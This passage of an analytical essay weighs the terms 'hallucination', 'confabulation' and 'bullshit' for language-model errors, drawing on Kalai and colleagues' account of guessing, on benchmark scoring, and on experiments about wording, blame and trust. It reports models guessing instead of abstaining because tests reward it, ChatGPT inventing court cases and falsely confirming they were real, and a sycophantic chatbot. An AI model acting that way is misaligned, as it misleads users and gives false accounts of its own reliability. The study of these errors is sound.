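Here δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability it gives to answers above the threshold and those answers' real share of the training text. They argue that δ is normally small after this stage of training. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.005. If the model would misjudge 10% of the examples and δ is close to zero, it must get at least about 19.5% of its own answers wrong.

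Some facts are especially hard for a model to learn because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contains no errors.

This result supports the claim that a model can produce falsehoods without malfunctioning. It also supports the authors' 2026 reply to Licon, in which they deny that bad training data are the cause. But the result holds for any model fitted closely enough to the distribution of language, whether or not it predicts one word at a time, which is the feature of LLMs that the authors emphasise.

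Fine-tuning could then teach a model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute much of this failure to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for abstaining.

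In the lighthouse example, suppose the model's 0.55 for 1871 is a fair estimate of its chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, answering "1871" has an expected score of 0.55 and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model does better to guess. Kalai and colleagues would instead tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With *t* at 0.9, the deduction is 9 points and the expected score for "1871" falls to 0.55 − 0.45 × 9 = −3.5, so the model does better to abstain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models estimate their own reliability reasonably accurately on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, so they may often have the information they need to decide when to abstain.

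Kalai and colleagues compare the guessing to students bluffing in an exam, and an unprepared student is one of Frankfurt's examples of a bullshitter. But the comparison supports Slater and his co-authors less than it seems to. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice test wants the answer to be right, because only right answers earn marks, but does not care whether he knows it. Tests scored this way encourage developers to produce models that treat a guess like knowledge, but they still reward truth over falsehood. Such guessing fits a definition of bullshit as speaking without adequate evidence, which Fisher (2024) mentions in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, but not the rival definition of bullshit as indifference to truth.

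Leading models differ greatly in how much they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the questions it does not answer correctly. In late 2026, this rate was high for some models and much lower for others.

These models are all LLMs, so what LLMs have in common cannot explain the differences. This fits Fisher's conclusion that LLMs need not bullshit if they have suitable guardrails, and that their tendency to do so depends on how each one is made. But the rate does not measure how often a model is wrong overall. A hypothetical model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest is wrong 10% of the time, while one that answers 30% correctly and guesses wrongly on only a fifth of the rest is wrong 14% of the time. A low rate also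 does not prove that a model is tracking truth, since a developer could achieve one by training it to decline anything obscure, including questions it would have got right.

### When the output is right

In Scientific American, Slater and his co-authors wrote that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". This follows from their premises, because if the same process produces both true and false statements and is indifferent to truth, all of those statements are bullshit.

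Wyatt tests the claim with two cases. In one, a philosopher asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on deflationary theories of truth, and none of the articles it lists exist. In the other, the philosopher gives Claude a draft paper and asks for a report in the style of a tough referee for the journal *Mind*. The report identifies serious flaws that the philosopher had missed, and the paper improves as a result. On Slater and his co-authors' account, both the reading list and the report are bullshit.

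That seems right about the list but wrong about the report. A bluffing student can guess a true answer, but a report that finds several real flaws in a new argument almost certainly depends on what the argument says. The authors can insist that "bullshit" describes how a text was produced, and that the user cannot tell in advance whether the next answer will be like the list or like the report. That uncertainty is a good reason to check the report, but people also check their colleagues' comments without calling them bullshit.

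Wyatt would instead define bullshit by the output. An assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. On this definition, the invented list is bullshit and the report is not. Wyatt counts a system as bullshitting when it is running a process that produces bullshit more often than not, so the verdict can change with the model and the question. One of Wyatt's examples is a model that was trained only on medical articles from 2000 to 2025 and has learned never to abstain. It is disposed to produce bullshit when asked when Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman in Thomas Jefferson's household, was born. A model lacks that disposition if it was trained on a wide range of early American history and answers only when it has the information. This account fits the differences between models on AA-Omniscience better than a single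 verdict on all LLMs does.

The drawback of a definition that looks only at the output is that it can count honest mistakes as bullshit. A careful historian who misremembers Hemings's year of birth may also fail to further the inquiry. Frankfurt wanted to distinguish people who try to get things right from people who do not bother, and this definition cannot do that. Slater and his co-authors are arguing about that distinction when they deny that a false output is a failed attempt at a true one, though it may not matter to someone stuck with a useless reading list.

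## Do the words mislead the public, investors and policymakers?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also think that the wrong word does practical harm. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Few investors, policymakers or members of the public know how AI works, so they judge it by the metaphors they hear.
2. "Hallucination" suggests a system that misperceives things but is trying to report what it perceives or believes.
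3. People who hear the word therefore misjudge how far they can rely on the system.
4. They then make worse decisions about using, funding and regulating it.

These are mostly claims about how people react, but the three philosophers offer no survey or experiment to support them. Even their claim about what the words mean is partly empirical, because newspaper readers may not understand a word the way psychologists define it.

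They think the word could feed hype among enthusiasts and needlessly alarm the public. It could also make people too trusting of answers that happen to be right, lead developers to try remedies that don't work, and misdirect research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It could shift blame from makers and users to the program. In Scientific American, they compare the danger to the false sense of security that some people get from "self driving" cars.

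Hype and alarm are opposite reactions. Different people could react in different ways, but the prediction is hard to test unless the authors specify who will react in which way. It also isn't obvious that "hallucination" makes a chatbot sound reliable, since few people would rely on a witness who hallucinates. The worry has to be that people think hallucinations are rare and are less careful the rest of the time.

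### The invented court cases

Each word suggests a different account of how ChatGPT's invented court cases ended up in the lawyer's brief in 2023:

| Word | Cause | Remedy | Who seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The program lost touch with the real cases | Connect it to a legal database | The program, or the engineers who should have fixed it |
| Confabulation | It lacked the cases and filled the gap | Supply what is missing, or train it to admit gaps | Perhaps nobody, since nobody meant to deceive |
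| Bullshit | It wrote what a brief usually looks like, whether or not the cases existed | Check every citation, or use something else | The lawyer who relied on it and the company that offered it |

"Bullshit" does best in the table on responsibility. But the lawyer told the court that he had not known ChatGPT's output could be false, so probably no metaphor had misled him. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Any of the three words would have given him reason to distrust that reply, because people who hallucinate or confabulate are also poor judges of their own stories.

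The word did not protect him either. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote of "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations", and fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000. In 2024 the American Bar Association issued guidance on generative AI that uses the word "hallucinations" and still makes lawyers responsible for checking what they file. The choice of metaphor seems to matter little where a profession has clear rules about responsibility.

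### Connecting models to real sources

The argument about remedies is easier to check. Slater and his co-authors think the word "hallucination" encourages developers to connect chatbots to real sources, a remedy they say has failed.

Later measurements show that this remedy often helps a great deal. In 2025 OpenAI reported results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its model GPT-4o answered 38% correctly on its own, and a version that could search the web answered 90% correctly.

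The gains are smaller on harder tasks. In a 2025 study, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that draw on legal databases. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a database. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported in October 2025 that, of about 3,000 answers four AI assistants gave to questions about the news, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major inaccuracies. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current error rates.

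So connecting models to sources no longer fails, and someone who took "hallucination" at face value would have chosen a useful remedy. Slater and his co-authors can also explain the improvement, since adding a relevant document to the prompt makes a correct answer a more likely continuation. Their account also fits many of the remaining errors, in which a real citation makes an unsupported claim look well sourced. The evidence on retrieval therefore doesn't favour either word.

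The legal study gives some support to their worry about hype. Some providers had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations, or their citations as "hallucination-free". A buyer could easily take that to mean the answers are correct, but a real citation may not support the answer. The word "hallucination" makes such promises easy to write because it sounds like the name of a specific fault that a company can remove.

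There is less sign that the word has misdirected specialists. Kalai and colleagues used "hallucinate" in the title of their 2025 paper and still blamed much of the problem on tests that reward guessing. Someone who thought the trouble was indifference to truth would also recommend changing those rewards. Freire and colleagues describe a related case, in which Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" has led experts to overestimate AI and pursue questionable research. But that word credits the model with a success rather than a failure.

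### Who gets the blame

The concern about blame came partly from Benj Edwards, who noted that talk of hallucinations may let a company blame its model for bad output instead of taking responsibility. But "ChatGPT is bullshitting" also blames the program. Both terms can be used in sentences about what a person did, such as "The lawyer filed bullshit that ChatGPT had produced" and "The lawyer filed hallucinated cases".

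Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether such differences in grammar matter. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, the chatbot "tried to provide" good advice and "made an error". The other version presented it more as a tool that a company had designed to provide advice. The students then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

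The results are hard to interpret. In a statistical model that accounted for the students' experience with AI, students held the company less responsible when they read about the chatbot as an agent (p = 0.036). But the company's plain average rating was slightly higher for the agent version (72) than for the tool version (69). Averages describe these ratings poorly because they clustered at several points on the scale, but a finding that depends this much on the choice of statistical model needs to be replicated. The effect on the company's responsibility was also stronger among students with more AI experience, whereas Slater and his co-authors worry about people with little technical knowledge. The results for the chatbot's own responsibility were closer to what they would expect, since only the less experienced students blamed it more when the story presented it as an agent. Petersen's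 doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), also found that such wording can raise the responsibility readers assign to AI, for good outcomes as well as bad.

A much larger experiment found no such effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans without a computing background seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the packets used human-like wording, such as "how they think", and half used neutral wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading the articles, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for harm in short stories. In one story, a restaurant chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergies.

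The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which here express how many times more probable the results are if the wording has no effect than if it has one. They treated values above 3 as moderate evidence of no effect:

| Responsibility of | All packets | Language-model packets only |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| The developer or deployer | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| The AI system | 7.3 | 2.8 |

Across all packets, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 opinions measured and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker, favouring no effect on seven of the 13.

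Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively, so one reading session can change minds. But even the warnings barely changed how they ranked users and developers, which suggests that the experiment was not a very sensitive test of blame. The experiment also could not detect the effect of hearing a word like "hallucination" for years.

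Companies can try to shift blame for AI falsehoods without calling them "hallucinations" or "confabulations". In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

### Trust and checking

If the words do harm, people who hear them should be more likely to rely on answers they ought to check. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They showed people a short video that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or no video at all. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to LLMs, such as having intentions or remembering things.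 Their ratings averaged 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. This supports the claim that descriptions affect what people believe about AI.

The effect on behaviour was much smaller. In a second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot, and the videos did not detectably change how much they relied on it overall. However, people who had seen the machine video, which explained next-word prediction, relied on it less when its answers were inconsistent. That is encouraging for Slater and his co-authors, who give their readers much the same explanation, but an invented citation usually comes with no visible inconsistency to warn the reader.

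Explicit warnings also change opinions more than behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), researchers tested labels on a chatbot that agreed too readily with its users. Among 2,610 people, labels that named this fault lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had little influence on whether people were swayed by the chatbot's advice. "Bullshit" is a blunter warning, but it could well do little to change behaviour too.

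Expressing doubt in the answer itself seems to work better. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) describes an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Users can see from such a phrase which answer to check, which they can't learn from a general name for AI errors.

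People can also become wary of AI while using the word "hallucination". In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 31% of participants reported a significant loss of trust after encountering hallucinations, 20% a small loss and 49% no change. One who saw an example during the survey wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". Slater and his co-authors want people to have a similar attitude towards a chatbot's correct answers, and they expected the word to discourage it. But the survey had no comparison group that saw the same example under another name.

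None of these experiments directly compares "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". A researcher could do so by giving people reports of the lawyer's case that differ only in that word, then measuring whom they blame and how often they check a chatbot's later answers. The evidence so far suggests that any effect of a single word on behaviour is probably small, though even a small effect could matter when millions of people use the word.

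### Officials, companies and investors

Official writers don't all use "hallucination". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose "confabulation" for its 2024 profile of the risks of generative AI, and mentions "hallucinations" as a colloquial name. NIST explains that such errors are a natural result of how the models are designed, and gives next-token prediction as an example. Its staff evidently understood this without calling the errors "bullshit", although a legislator who reads only the heading might miss the explanation. In June 2025 the High Court in London used no metaphor when it dealt with lawyers' fake citations. It warned that a chatbot's coherent and plausible answers may be entirely incorrect.

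Pantsar and Fabry suspect that technology companies have a commercial reason to prefer "hallucination". They argue that chatbot mistakes are inevitable with current designs, and that companies in a competitive market may not want to call them mistakes. They think the word may be a "sleight of hand" that hides a weakness in the product.

This is plausible, but they offer it only as a suspicion, and some of the evidence points the other way. Researchers were using the word before ChatGPT existed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it warned that the program "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (quoted by Petersen and Almor). IBM's 2024 definition of hallucinations, which appears in *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2024), openly describes the outputs as false or misleading. However, it attributes them to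 limited training data, bias in the model and the complexity of language, and omits the way LLMs generate text, which Slater and his co-authors consider the real cause. "Hallucination" is also striking enough that newspapers put it in headlines, so a company that wanted to hide a defect could have chosen a duller word.

The claim about investors has the least support, since none of these experiments studied them. Investors can react sharply to a public mistake. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard getting a fact about a space telescope wrong. But that reaction doesn't show whether talk of hallucinations makes investors underestimate how common such mistakes are.

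### "Bullshit" in the classroom

Slater and his co-authors recommend the word "bullshit", which could also have bad effects. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the rhetoric of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where teachers and universities are deciding what to allow. Routledge argues that it conflicts with the current consensus on good teaching practice, undermines efforts to reduce the harm from AI tools, and obscures opportunities in the technology and in the reforms that education now needs.

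Slater and his co-authors could reply that students should be wary, and that a teacher can call a chatbot a bullshit machine and still show a class how to use it. A conflict with recommended practice also doesn't show how students react to the word. But Routledge is judging "bullshit" by the standard that its defenders apply to "hallucination", which is whether the word leads people to make good decisions. A student who has had useful comments on a draft from a chatbot may think a teacher is wrong to say that everything it writes is bullshit, and may then also ignore the teacher's advice to check its references.
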